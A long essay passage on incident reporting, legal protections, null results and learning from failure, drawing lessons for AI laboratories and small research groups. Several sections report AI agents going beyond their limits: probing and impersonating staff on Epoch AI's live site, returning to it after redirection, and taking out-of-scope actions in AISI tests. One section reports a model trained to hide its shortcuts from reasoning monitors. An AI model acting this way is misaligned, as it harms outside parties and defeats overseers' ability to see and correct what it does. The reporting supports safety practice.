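Suppose a laboratory's post-mortem contains the sentence "two engineers saw agents using this channel in May and did not know whom to tell". Other laboratories can learn a lot from it by checking whether their own engineers know whom to tell. But a lawyer for the company that the agents attacked would also want it, because it establishes that the laboratory knew of the danger two months earlier. Hoefer describes this as the main difficulty with incident reports, which become more sensitive as they become more useful.

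The White House's demand does not ease this problem. The Super Intelligence Force told companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement and said it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. AI companies are being told to report to people with considerable power over them, whereas American pilots send their reports to NASA because it has no power over them.

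The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This helps a little, but a report can still be damaging evidence, because the facts in it may be enough to show wrongdoing.

Companies without legal protection often have lawyers run the investigation, hoping that a court will treat the findings as confidential legal advice. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to cyberattacks for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers sometimes told investigators not to write a report, or not to put their recommendations in writing, to keep the findings out of court. This left the engineers who had to repair the systems with less information. The tactic is also unreliable. In 2020, a federal court ordered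 the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach, although the bank's lawyers had commissioned it.

A *safe harbour* is a legal promise that those who report under set conditions will not be penalised for what they report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes one for AI developers. It suggests that developers pay something like a bond before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. This might discourage a company from leaving the first time it has something embarrassing to report. Medicine and aviation have more experience with such protections and have designed them in different ways.

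### Privilege for patient-safety work

*Privilege* is a legal rule that keeps a document from being used as evidence in court. Congress created a privilege for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

A hospital sets up a system for collecting safety reports and analyses. It sends this material to a *patient safety organisation*, a federally listed outside body that looks for patterns in reports from many hospitals and returns advice. In exchange, the material becomes confidential, so patients who sue and most regulators can't obtain it. The hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

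The privilege covers the hospital's analysis but not the underlying records. A patient can still get her medical chart, question the nurse under oath and hire an expert, but she can't get the memo in which the hospital worked out why its two drug cabinets were so easy to confuse. In a criminal case, a judge can read the protected material privately and release it if it contains evidence of a crime and the court can't reasonably get that evidence elsewhere.

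Hospitals have tried to extend the privilege too far. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the family of a woman who had suffered a severe brain injury asked for the hospital's reports on harmful incidents. The hospital refused, claiming the reports were privileged because it had placed them in its patient-safety system. Florida's Supreme Court ruled for the family because state law already required the hospital to keep those reports, and placing them in that system did not make them privileged.

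Participation is voluntary, and in 2019 the health department's Inspector General found that only 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those hospitals considered this valuable, but their opinion is not evidence that fewer patients came to harm.

### Mandatory reporting with protection in European aviation

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires aviation staff to report certain events and protects those who do. Pilots, mechanics, controllers and ground staff must report within 72 hours, and their employer has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. If the employer finds a real or possible risk, it must generally send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and final results within three months.

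The duty covers near misses, because the regulation defines an *occurrence* as any event that endangers people or could do so if nobody corrects it. A separate EU regulation lists the types of event that staff must report, so a mechanic who finds a cracked bolt doesn't have to judge whether it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Staff can report other events voluntarily.

In return, the national database must not contain the reporter's name. Authorities must not bring proceedings over an unintended breach that they learned of only through the report, unless national criminal law applies. Employers must not penalise staff on the basis of a report, a protection that goes further than the American waiver of penalties for individual pilots. Every organisation must write just culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and staff can complain to a public body if their employer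 breaks those rules.

The protection has two main exceptions: wilful misconduct, and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure to take the care evidently required, where this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Criminal law also considerably weakens the protection in practice, since prosecutors in some countries open cases after accidents more readily than those in others.

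The AI laws require only the company to report incidents. An engineer who notices an escaped agent has no legal duty to report it, and if her manager decides that it doesn't meet the reporting threshold, it may go unreported. In European aviation, a mechanic would break the law by keeping quiet about a safety incident, so she can cite her legal duty if her manager would prefer that she not report it.

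### Does protection hide wrongdoing?

The obvious objection is that a company could use the protection to hide evidence. It might label every embarrassing message "safety analysis", or report its own negligence promptly and then claim immunity for it. The industry would learn from the failure while the people harmed bore the losses. AI companies also have more money and lawyers than most hospitals, so they would probably try harder to widen what the protection covers.

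Lawmakers usually answer with restrictions on what the protection covers:

- Original records stay available. For an AI company these would include network logs, transcripts, settings files and ordinary messages between staff.
- Crimes, deliberate violations and gross negligence get no protection, and neither does concealment.
- Authorities may still act on what they learn from another source. A report does not erase the event.
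- The company still has to tell the people it harmed, and they can still claim compensation.

If an agent broke into a firm's database and the firm sued, the firm would get the logs and the emails about the deadline, and it could question the engineers in court. It would not get the protected analysis, including the engineers' opinion that they should have noticed the problem in May.

This compromise may work less well for AI than for medicine. A patient's lawyer can hire a doctor to read a chart, but few people outside the leading laboratories could make sense of tens of thousands of messages between agents, and the model may no longer be running. The protected analysis could be the only account that outsiders can understand. Lawmakers could require a factual report of the timeline and the systems affected, which courts could use, and protect only the opinions and recommendations. American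 air accident investigators already separate facts from conclusions in roughly this way.

### Protection for whistleblowers

If a company decides not to report a danger, California's SB 53 protects employees who do, provided their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors at least every quarter.

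These limits exclude many people. An engineer who maintains the test network may not count as someone who manages catastrophic risk, and a contractor isn't an employee. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but only if they report suspected lawbreaking, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people an employee may tell. The law might therefore have done little for one of the three people OpenAI dismissed in October, a researcher who said he was dismissed over his contacts with METR.

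Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, who report breaches of the AI Act. They can report directly to an authority, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool. They can also go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations.

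These laws do little to protect people who make the most common kind of report. A researcher who admits that she nearly started a test with the internet connection on is not exposing a crime, a breach of the AI Act or a catastrophic danger, so her protection still depends almost entirely on her employer's policy.

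## Failed experiments, null results and errors in research groups

Most failures in research break no law and harm nobody outside the group. For example, a method doesn't work, a published number turns out to be wrong, or an experiment gets out of control. Each needs a different response.

| Failure | Example | Who needs to know | What the group should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea did not work | A new way of detecting a model's lies does no better than an old one | Anyone who might try the same idea | Publish the null result |
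| Published work contains an error | A bug in the scoring code inflated the main result | Everyone who relied on the paper | Correct or retract it, and explain the error |
| An experiment causes an accident | An AI agent reaches a real website | The website's owner, then other groups running similar tests | Stop the test, call the owner, hold a post-mortem |

A null result, in which the expected effect does not appear or the method does not work, can happen without anyone making a mistake. If a supervisor treats null results as mistakes, students will learn to pick ideas that are more likely to work.

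### Ideas that did not work

Journals usually review a study after its results are known, so they can favour positive results. For a *registered report*, reviewers judge the question, the methods and the planned analysis before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* began offering the format in 2013.

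*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

To see how odd 96% is, suppose that half of all hypotheses are true, that a study detects a true effect 80% of the time, and that it gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The share of positive results should then be:

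0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%

Even if every hypothesis were true, these studies would find support for only 80% of them. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to be right nearly every time and run unusually sensitive studies. More probably, many null results went unpublished, or researchers tried different analyses until one supported their hypothesis.

Repeated studies explain little of the gap between the two groups of papers. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, sometimes because people doubted the originals, but even among the reports that tested something new, only about half found support for their hypotheses. The groups may also differ because researchers choose registered reports for risky hypotheses.

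Researchers tried a similar format in 2020 and 2021 at workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The format doesn't suit a researcher who runs thirty small experiments in a week, each depending on the one before, because they can't wait for a reviewer to approve the plan. Registration makes more sense for a single expensive test of a claim that others will rely on, such as whether a monitor catches sabotage. The team has less reason to make the test easy because publication is already guaranteed.

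Machine learning also has a few places to publish null results:

- *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* is a series of workshops, begun at NeurIPS in 2020, for good ideas that unexpectedly failed.
- The *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP*, which also began in 2020, does the same for research on language.
- *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal launched in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. A paper doesn't have to beat the best existing method.

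Hiring committees generally give workshop papers less weight than main conference papers, so a student who spends a month writing up a null result for a workshop may miss the chance to do work that would help their career more. A short online post takes a day or two and is often enough to report the result.

#### Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders

A null result can also come from a bug or a weak test, so readers need evidence that the experiment would have succeeded if the idea had been right. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, provided an unusually good example in AI safety.

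The team had put a lot of work into *sparse autoencoders*, which are second, smaller networks that translate a model's internal activity into a few active "features" out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can understand, such as a mention of weapons. In 2024 the team had released hundreds of these autoencoders for other researchers to use.

In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They wanted a detector for harmful intent in users' requests that would also work on kinds of requests it had not seen in training. They compared detectors built from the autoencoder's features with a *linear probe*, a much simpler tool that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw internal numbers.

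The linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single feature fit even its training examples poorly. One that combined about twenty features fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. The team then closed about half of this gap by training new autoencoders on chat data.

This failure is informative because the probe succeeded, which shows that the model's internal activity contained the information needed for the task. The poor results therefore can't be explained by the task being impossible. When the team ran a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of that activity, it did worse than on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost useful information.

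The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders and moved people to other projects. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders. But the researchers said the tools were not useless and had helped find flaws in datasets.

Other researchers could then test how widely the result applied. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, working separately, had compared autoencoders with linear probes on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. Later in 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. This is a fair objection, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of the concept. The null result didn't end the research, and DeepMind released a new set of autoencoders that December, but it gave students choosing a thesis topic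 a much better idea of what autoencoders could do.

DeepMind could publish this more easily than many others could, because its researchers had salaries and other projects to move to. A doctoral student three years into a thesis on sparse autoencoders would have had far more to lose from running the same comparison.

### Errors in published work

Researchers who lose confidence in their own papers often tell nobody. Julia Rohrer and colleagues set up the Loss-of-Confidence Project to make it easier to speak up. They invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own findings, and accepted only cases where the author took responsibility for the problem. They advertised the project widely and published 13 statements in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021). Some authors had made mistakes in their methods, some had drawn conclusions their data didn't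 support, and some had tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

Rohrer and colleagues surveyed about 300 researchers from various fields. 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, but few had said so publicly. People who care about the subject may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower, but it would still be much larger than the number of public statements suggests.

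Many of these authors had no obvious procedure to follow. Journals issue corrections for wrong numbers and retractions for papers whose findings are unreliable. Neither may suit an author whose numbers are right but who now thinks she tested the idea badly. She can put a dated note on her website and beside the paper's code, where people who want to build on the work are likely to see it.

#### What a retraction costs

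Authors understandably fear for their reputations. *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), by Susan Feng Lu, Ginger Zhe Jin and colleagues, measured part of this damage by comparing the earlier papers of authors who had a paper retracted with closely matched papers by others. After a retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year. There was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves.

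This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that self-reporting protects researchers. Authors who report their own errors have usually made honest mistakes, while outsiders expose much of the fraud, so readers may be reacting to whether the error was honest rather than to who reported it. Citations are also a poor measure of whether someone gets a job.

Junior researchers have more reason to worry about retractions. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019), by the same research team, examined how the citation penalty for a retraction is divided among co-authors. Eminent authors lost few citations to their earlier work, while less eminent authors lost substantially more, especially when they had published with someone eminent. A professor's decision to retract a joint paper may therefore hurt her student more than it hurts her.

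Even so, researchers may overestimate how much admitting an error will harm them. Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 scientists about imaginary cases in which a finding failed to replicate. The scientists thought better of an author who admitted being wrong than of one who did not. They also expected a failed replication to hurt their own reputations more than someone else's.

Julia Strand, a psychologist at Carleton College, had to make this choice before she had tenure. She could not replicate one of her published results, and eventually found that a programming error in the experiment's timing had created the effect. She reported it to the journal and later wrote publicly about how frightened she had been. She received tenure and has since published exercises that help research groups catch such mistakes. Her outcome may not be typical, but students hear far fewer stories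 like hers than stories about disgrace.

#### An error published as a finding

A mistake led Google to a useful discovery in 2026. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which researchers read to check for bad behaviour.

Google described the results in October, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model, at least in part, to stop writing about its shortcuts.

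Someone who looked only at the first figure could have concluded that the penalty worked and kept using it. Google published both figures to show why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic had admitted a similar mistake in its training that August. Other companies should check their training code for this kind of error, since two leading developers have made it.

The accident was not a controlled experiment, and a single training run can't show how large the effect would be in another model. The error also supported a policy that Google already had, which made it easier to publish than one that counted against the policy.

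### Accidents during experiments

Biologists have had much longer than AI researchers to learn how accidents happen in small research groups. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 laboratory heads, technicians, research assistants and postdoctoral researchers who worked with infectious agents at the safety level common in universities. Vijayan also interviewed five people from commercial aviation for comparison, including cockpit crew and air traffic control staff.

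Of the 15 laboratory workers, one had no reporting system, and two had a system and a manager who encouraged them to use it. The other 12 had a system but used it only for serious incidents, deciding privately each time whether an event was worth reporting. They feared blame, looking clumsy or losing their jobs. Some mentioned complicated paperwork, or an employer whose official target was zero incidents. One complained that after a report the safety department sent out new rules without asking why the incident had happened.

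People could be afraid to report an accident even when it endangered their own health. One participant described a colleague who didn't wear safety goggles while taking HIV samples out of a freezer tank. The vials burst and some drops got into the colleague's eyes. The colleague expected a scolding, hesitated to tell even the supervisor, and reported the accident only after a lot of persuasion.

In another laboratory, senior staff taught newcomers to skip weighing the tubes that go into a centrifuge, a machine that spins samples at high speed and has to be balanced. When the centrifuge exploded, people blamed whoever had used it last, although nobody in the laboratory balanced the tubes. The laboratory then introduced a booking system, but only a few people used it, and even if everyone had, it would mainly have helped identify whom to blame next time.

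The aviation workers described a very different culture, but it was fairly new. In *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, a participant with more than 30 years in air traffic control recalled the "30-day club" of the early 1990s. Radar and voice tapes had to be kept for 30 days, so after a serious event people said nothing until the tapes were gone. Participants thought it had taken 15 to 20 years to make just culture part of aviation's rules and habits. One laboratory supervisor said their own team took only two or three years to stop seeing incident reports as negative.

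Vijayan recruited everyone through personal contacts. Vijayan asked laboratory workers "is there fear associated with reporting incidents", but asked aviation workers how their industry encouraged and supported reporting. These different questions probably exaggerated the contrast between the two groups. The laboratory workers' stories are still valuable because they explain how a group with a reporting system can end up with almost no reports.

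Vijayan suggests that laboratories collect reports and draw lessons from them instead of investigating every one. This is realistic for a group with little time, as long as it still investigates events like the burst vials.

#### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Even a small organisation's AI experiments can now affect outsiders. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, gave several agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for test answers that were not there. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events that month. Agents probed the site and impersonated staff, but did not reach any private data.

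Both organisations published reports on November 13. Neely (2026) pointed out in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that no regulator had required either report. Trajectory's was the more embarrassing. It had tried to fix the problem by directing the agents to a local copy of the website, but they went back to the real one twice. It also admitted a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

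Epoch was the victim and had less to admit, although many organisations prefer not to disclose that someone has probed their systems. In its report, Epoch proposed three minimum standards for organisations that evaluate AI.

1. *Informed consent before testing.* This is easiest when a tester can foresee which organisation its agents might approach. It can't protect a stranger whom nobody expected the agents to find, so the tester still needs a sealed network.
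2. *Active monitoring during the test.* Someone has to be watching who can stop it. If that person falls ill, a deputy takes over or the test waits.
3. *Full reporting afterwards.* The organisation whose systems the agents approached can then compare the report with its own records, as Epoch was able to do.

Trajectory's first remedy was weak because it relied on the agents accepting the copy, whereas blocking their route to the real site would have held regardless of what they believed. The agents were also told never to give up, although Anthropic's reruns showed that a model may readily quit a broken task if it can do so without penalty. Evaluators may have good reason to withhold that option if they want to learn how agents behave under pressure, but they should then expect the agents to test every barrier.

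Neely thinks both organisations stayed honest because each knew the other would publish. He may be right about this case, though he acknowledges that two reports are thin evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. That incentive disappears when the other party has noticed nothing, as with the companies that Anthropic's models broke into.

#### What other evaluators disclosed

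The test supplier Irregular gave a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain, a mistake any research group could make. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers normally check for such matches, but the domain was not widely known and their first review missed it.

A search can miss something, so a stronger fix is to use addresses ending in ".example" or ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. An agent may recognise these as artificial and behave differently, which would spoil some tests. For those tests, the group can buy a real domain for a few dollars a year, and an agent that visits it will find only the group's own page.

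The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its July 2026 tests found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. It noted that most of these actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so a reader could count 19 events, 10 events or only a few. If a research group publishes only one of these counts, or leaves out the runs without such actions, its record can't be compared with anyone else's.

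### What small groups lack

A university group of eight people has no safety office. Universities have committees that review research on dangerous pathogens and human subjects, but an experiment with an AI agent may fall under neither. A student who is worried about such an experiment will probably have to raise it with the supervisor who designed it.

The group also has no lawyer of its own. If a student's agent gets into a company's server and she honestly reports it to the company by email, she could be admitting that she broke computer misuse law. She should still send the email, but she needs someone at the university who can advise her within hours. The supervisor should find out who that is before the first experiment, and ask whether the university would defend a student who was following an approved plan. The laws that protect whistleblowers at large AI developers usually won't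 cover her.

Students and postdoctoral researchers have little job security. Their contracts may have only ten months left, and even with a kind supervisor, losing a semester can leave them with one less paper when they apply for jobs. Telling them that failure is welcome won't help much unless the group changes what it rewards.

Small groups have some advantages too. A group of eight can change a rule in one conversation, and it usually has fewer commercial secrets to protect. Its members are also likely to know when a colleague stayed up until three in the morning before a deadline, a detail that incident forms rarely include.

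### A routine for a small group

The routine below takes each member roughly two or three hours a month. It works best in groups where people already feel they can admit errors without humiliation, and it may help build that confidence.

#### A failure log

The group keeps one shared document with a row for each failed idea, error or near miss. Writing a row should take no more than five minutes. The entries might look like this:

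| What happened | Kind | What we know so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new lie detector did no better than a linear probe on three datasets | Idea | The probe scored 94%, so the data were good enough | Amara posts a two-page write-up by March 20 |
| The scoring script counted blank answers as correct | Error | It affects one table in our published paper | Jonas reruns the table this week and drafts a correction |
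| A test started with internet access on, and Mei stopped it after a minute | Near miss | No outside traffic in the network log | Luis makes the launch script check the connection |

The row for a failed idea should include what would have counted as success and why the test could have detected it. Otherwise a new student won't know whether the idea was bad or somebody gave up too soon.

For experiments with agents, the row needs a link to the full record of the run. Ezell and colleagues observe that incident reports based on public information leave out an agent's written reasoning and browser history, which can help explain what happened. A small group can save both automatically, but should keep them private because they may contain other people's data.

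#### A pre-mortem

A *pre-mortem* is a meeting before a project starts, at which everyone imagines that it has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). A group can do it in half an hour:

1. The project leader describes the plan and then says, "It is six months from now, and this has gone badly wrong."
2. Everyone writes down reasons for five minutes without talking.
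3. People read out one reason each in turn, starting with the most junior, until the lists run out.
4. The group picks the two or three most serious reasons and changes the plan to deal with them.
5. The leader writes down what result would make the group stop, and who may stop the experiment if something dangerous happens.

A pre-mortem asks participants for reasons a plan could fail, so a new student can criticise a professor's plan without seeming disloyal. The evidence for the method is modest. In an experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010), a pre-mortem lowered students' confidence in a plan for handling a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticising it did. The experiment measured confidence, so it can't show whether pre-mortems make plans turn out better.

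Somebody should always ask what happens in an experiment with AI agents if the task is impossible, the network is open, or the person in charge is away. Those three questions would have covered much of what went wrong at Trajectory.

#### A monthly review

Once a month the group spends an hour on the log. Members other than the supervisor take turns chairing the meeting. The group first checks whether people finished last month's repairs. It then discusses one entry in depth, using a short version of a post-mortem, and reads quickly through the rest for patterns. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation and healthcare also use their reports both to study single cases and to analyse many together. With only five or ten entries a month, a small group won't get reliable statistics, but it may notice that three people have been misled by the same confusing setting.

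The group also decides which entries other people need. It might publish a null result as a short post, and it reports an error in shared code to everyone known to use that code. If an error affected a real person or organisation, the group should have told them long before the meeting.

After a month with no entries, the chair can ask each person what took longer than expected. The answers will often belong in the log.

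#### An outside person

Each member of a research group needs the name of someone in another group who will receive reports in confidence. That person should be senior enough to call the supervisor and say that an experiment must stop. Two groups in different departments can do this for each other at no cost.

The outsider can also help when co-authors disagree about a correction. Suppose a student finds a bug that halves the main effect in the group's best-known paper, and her supervisor thinks the bug is too small to mention. The outsider can read the code, give a written opinion and, if the supervisor still refuses to correct the paper, go with the student to the university's research integrity office. This is a lot to ask of a colleague, so the two groups should agree on it before anyone needs it.

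#### Credit for corrections

A correction should name the person who found the error, and if she did substantial work to fix it, she should be an author. Supervisors can also describe this work in reference letters. Readers learn more about a young researcher from a sentence like "she found a mistake in my code and was right to insist that we correct it" than they would from another paper. A group that lists its publications on a web page can list corrections and null results there too.

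Paying people to find errors can also help. In 2024 researchers at the University of Bern started a programme called ERROR, which pays specialists to look for mistakes in published papers, with larger payments for serious ones. Authors have to agree to the check and also receive a small payment. A group without a grant for this could offer dinner to anyone who finds a bug in its code before publication.

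The supervisor should also protect the student's time. If a correction takes six weeks, the student's deadline should move by the same amount. A sound null result from a risky project should count as a thesis chapter, and the supervisor should promise this in writing when the project begins. The promise works like a registered report within one group, because the student knows that a good test will count whatever the result.

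## Whether these practices reduce harm, and what differs in AI

A research group can keep a failure log and hold monthly reviews without knowing whether it has become safer. Reports are the easiest thing to count, but their number can rise even as incidents become rarer.

### What a count of reports can show

The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that someone reports each one. Suppose a laboratory has 100 incidents in a year and its staff report 10% of them:

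100 × 10% = 10 reports

The laboratory then repairs its launch tool, shortens the reporting form and promises not to punish honest mistakes. The next year it has 70 incidents, and staff report 40% of them:

70 × 40% = 28 reports

Incidents have fallen by 30%, but reports have almost tripled. A director who saw only the reports might think the laboratory had become more dangerous and undo the changes. But the same 28 reports could have come from 280 incidents at the old reporting rate, and then the director would be right to worry. The director can tell from a rising count that people are using the system, but not whether incidents are becoming more common.

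A fall in the number of incident reports is just as ambiguous. Carl Macrae (2015) pointed out in *The problem with incident reporting* that staff may have got used to a problem, grown tired of reporting it or stopped noticing it.

Report counts are more useful when somebody measures the reporting rate separately. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. That rate has little room to rise, so a large increase in reports would almost certainly mean more collisions.

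A laboratory can estimate what share of incidents its staff report by searching a random sample of its test logs. If the search finds 20 incidents and staff had reported 8 of them, the reporting rate is about 40%, so a total of 28 reports would suggest about 70 incidents. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%. The search will also miss kinds of incident that nobody thought to look for.

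Three other measures are better guides to whether a laboratory is learning:

- *Repeat incidents* are those with a cause that the laboratory had already identified. Macrae observes that many reports of the same event suggest a strong culture of reporting and a poor culture of learning.
- *Time to detection* is the gap between an incident and the moment somebody notices it. The average can get worse for a good reason, because a laboratory that searches its old logs for the first time will find old incidents. It should list those separately.
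- *Verified fixes* are the share of promised repairs that someone has tested and found to work.

### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals offer the most evidence, because many adopted incident reporting after *To Err Is Human* and researchers studied the results. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies from a search covering 1999 to early 2014.

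Eight of the studies compared reporting with other ways of finding incidents, such as reviewing patients' charts. Reporting was not clearly better. Chart reviewers often found more incidents, but in one intensive care unit only staff reports included near misses and faulty equipment.

The other 35 studies looked at what reporting led to, and nearly all described practical fixes. At a British children's hospital, medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 per year after two people began checking drugs before dispensing them. In a radiotherapy department at Johns Hopkins, physicists hid the treatment fields that a patient did not need, and staff reported no further treatments in the wrong order. All four studies of new technology reported success. Twelve studies described training, but only one gave evidence that it had made patients safer.

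Stavropoulou and colleagues found claims of improved hospital safety culture in ten studies, but none convinced them. The most impressive figure came from a group of 36 American hospitals and affiliates, where the death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell by 26%. The group was running several other improvement programmes at the time, so nobody could tell how much reporting had contributed.

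Some of these studies also measured success by counting reports. Reports of violence and self-harm fell after a secure hospital in Wales changed its staffing and added therapy groups. Staff could have been reporting a smaller share of incidents, though that is less likely with violence than with dosing errors, because violence is hard to overlook.

The review found little evidence that reporting systems reduce harm, but it didn't show that they fail to reduce it. Many of the studies never measured harm to patients, and the reviewers chose studies for their relevance without grading their quality. They noticed that reporting was more likely to improve safety where everyone agreed on what counted as an incident, as in blood transfusion.

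Macrae thinks healthcare copied the wrong part of aviation's incident reporting. It built online forms, categories and databases, but not teams to investigate the reports and make changes. "We collect too much and do too little," he wrote. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the National Health Service's reporting system were patient falls, which hospitals could count in other ways. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3% of processed reports included a written recommendation for preventing a repeat.

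Incident reporting takes time. Stavropoulou and colleagues quote an estimate that the NHS system took the equivalent of 1,184 employees filling in forms full time. Preventable harm is still common, though nobody knows how common it would be without incident reporting. According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a 2018 study at 11 Massachusetts hospitals found preventable harm in 7% of admissions.

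### Rockets and heart surgery

Other researchers have examined whether organisations learn from failure at all, with or without a reporting system. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied rocket launches, where failure is hard to hide. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business.

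Madsen and Desai found that organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record. Their model also implied that organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. The organisations learned little from near misses. In 2002, foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, but NASA did little about it. After foam led to the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven the following year, investigators recommended 29 changes.

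But the statistical method behind this kind of result has a flaw, which *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* showed with simulated data. The paper simulated 1,000 events, each with a 1% chance of failure, so that no learning could take place. It then used the running totals of past successes and failures to predict the next outcome, as many studies do. When this was repeated with 1,000 sets of random data, the method produced statistically significant "learning" in most of them.

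Sorting the events by the number of earlier failures shows why. Each group is a run of successes that ends with the next failure. Within each group, failure seems to become more likely as successes accumulate, and the risk then seems to drop after each failure. This drop comes entirely from the arithmetic of the totals, even though it looks like learning.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch study among those that used a similar method. This makes the result less certain but doesn't refute it, since the study's other statistical controls may have reduced the problem.

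The same paper applied a better method to more than 111,000 American liver transplants and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. After a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at that centre was, if anything, slightly more likely to die too. But the analysis covered at most the ten previous transplants, which an average centre performs in about three months, so it could easily have missed learning at a hospital that spent a year redesigning its procedures.

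Individuals may learn differently from organisations. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts through 6,516 operations that used a new technique for bypassing blocked arteries on a beating heart. They adjusted for the patients' health and for lasting differences between surgeons.

Surgeons who had accumulated more deaths among their own patients had worse results afterwards, but they had better results when more of their colleagues' patients at the same hospital had died. An increase of one standard deviation in colleagues' failures was associated with a 37.5% improvement, though this finding narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. KC et al. prefer the explanation that people attribute their own failures to bad luck and other people's to something avoidable.

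The flaw in the launch study tends to make failures look instructive, so it can't easily explain why surgeons did worse after their own. But a surgeon whose skills were declining could produce the same pattern. Questions about the data in some of Gino's other papers also led colleagues to set up Many Co-Authors, which records where the data in all her joint work came from. Those questions aren't evidence against the surgery study, but they make independent support more useful. *The effect of failure on performance over time* (Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos, 2020) also found that recent failures harmed later performance in heart surgery, and that the effect was weaker in teams whose members knew each other well.

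If the surgeons' results hold more widely, a laboratory should not leave the person who made a mistake to work out the lessons alone. It should also expect to learn a lot from other laboratories' failures, if it can find out about them.

### Why aviation's record proves less than it seems to

Supporters of incident reporting usually point to aviation, where reporting has surely helped make flying safer. The correction of the Gipper charts is good evidence that a report can remove a hazard, but it doesn't show how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

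The timing makes it very hard to work out whether the reporting system reduced accidents. The FAA required ground-proximity warning equipment on all airliners by December 1975, and NASA's reporting system opened four months later. Both address the kind of accident that destroyed Flight 514. Over the following decades, airlines also gained more reliable engines, better simulators, collision-warning equipment, and training that teaches junior crew to challenge a captain. No regulator kept a group of airlines out of the reporting system for comparison.

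Aviation also had decades of practice in investigating accidents before it began collecting reports, as Macrae emphasises. When a report about a chart arrived, somebody already had the job of checking charts and the authority to correct them. An AI company that installs a reporting form without such people is copying the hospitals. (Macrae had advised a parliamentary inquiry that recommended an independent investigator for the NHS, so he was not neutral about the remedy.)

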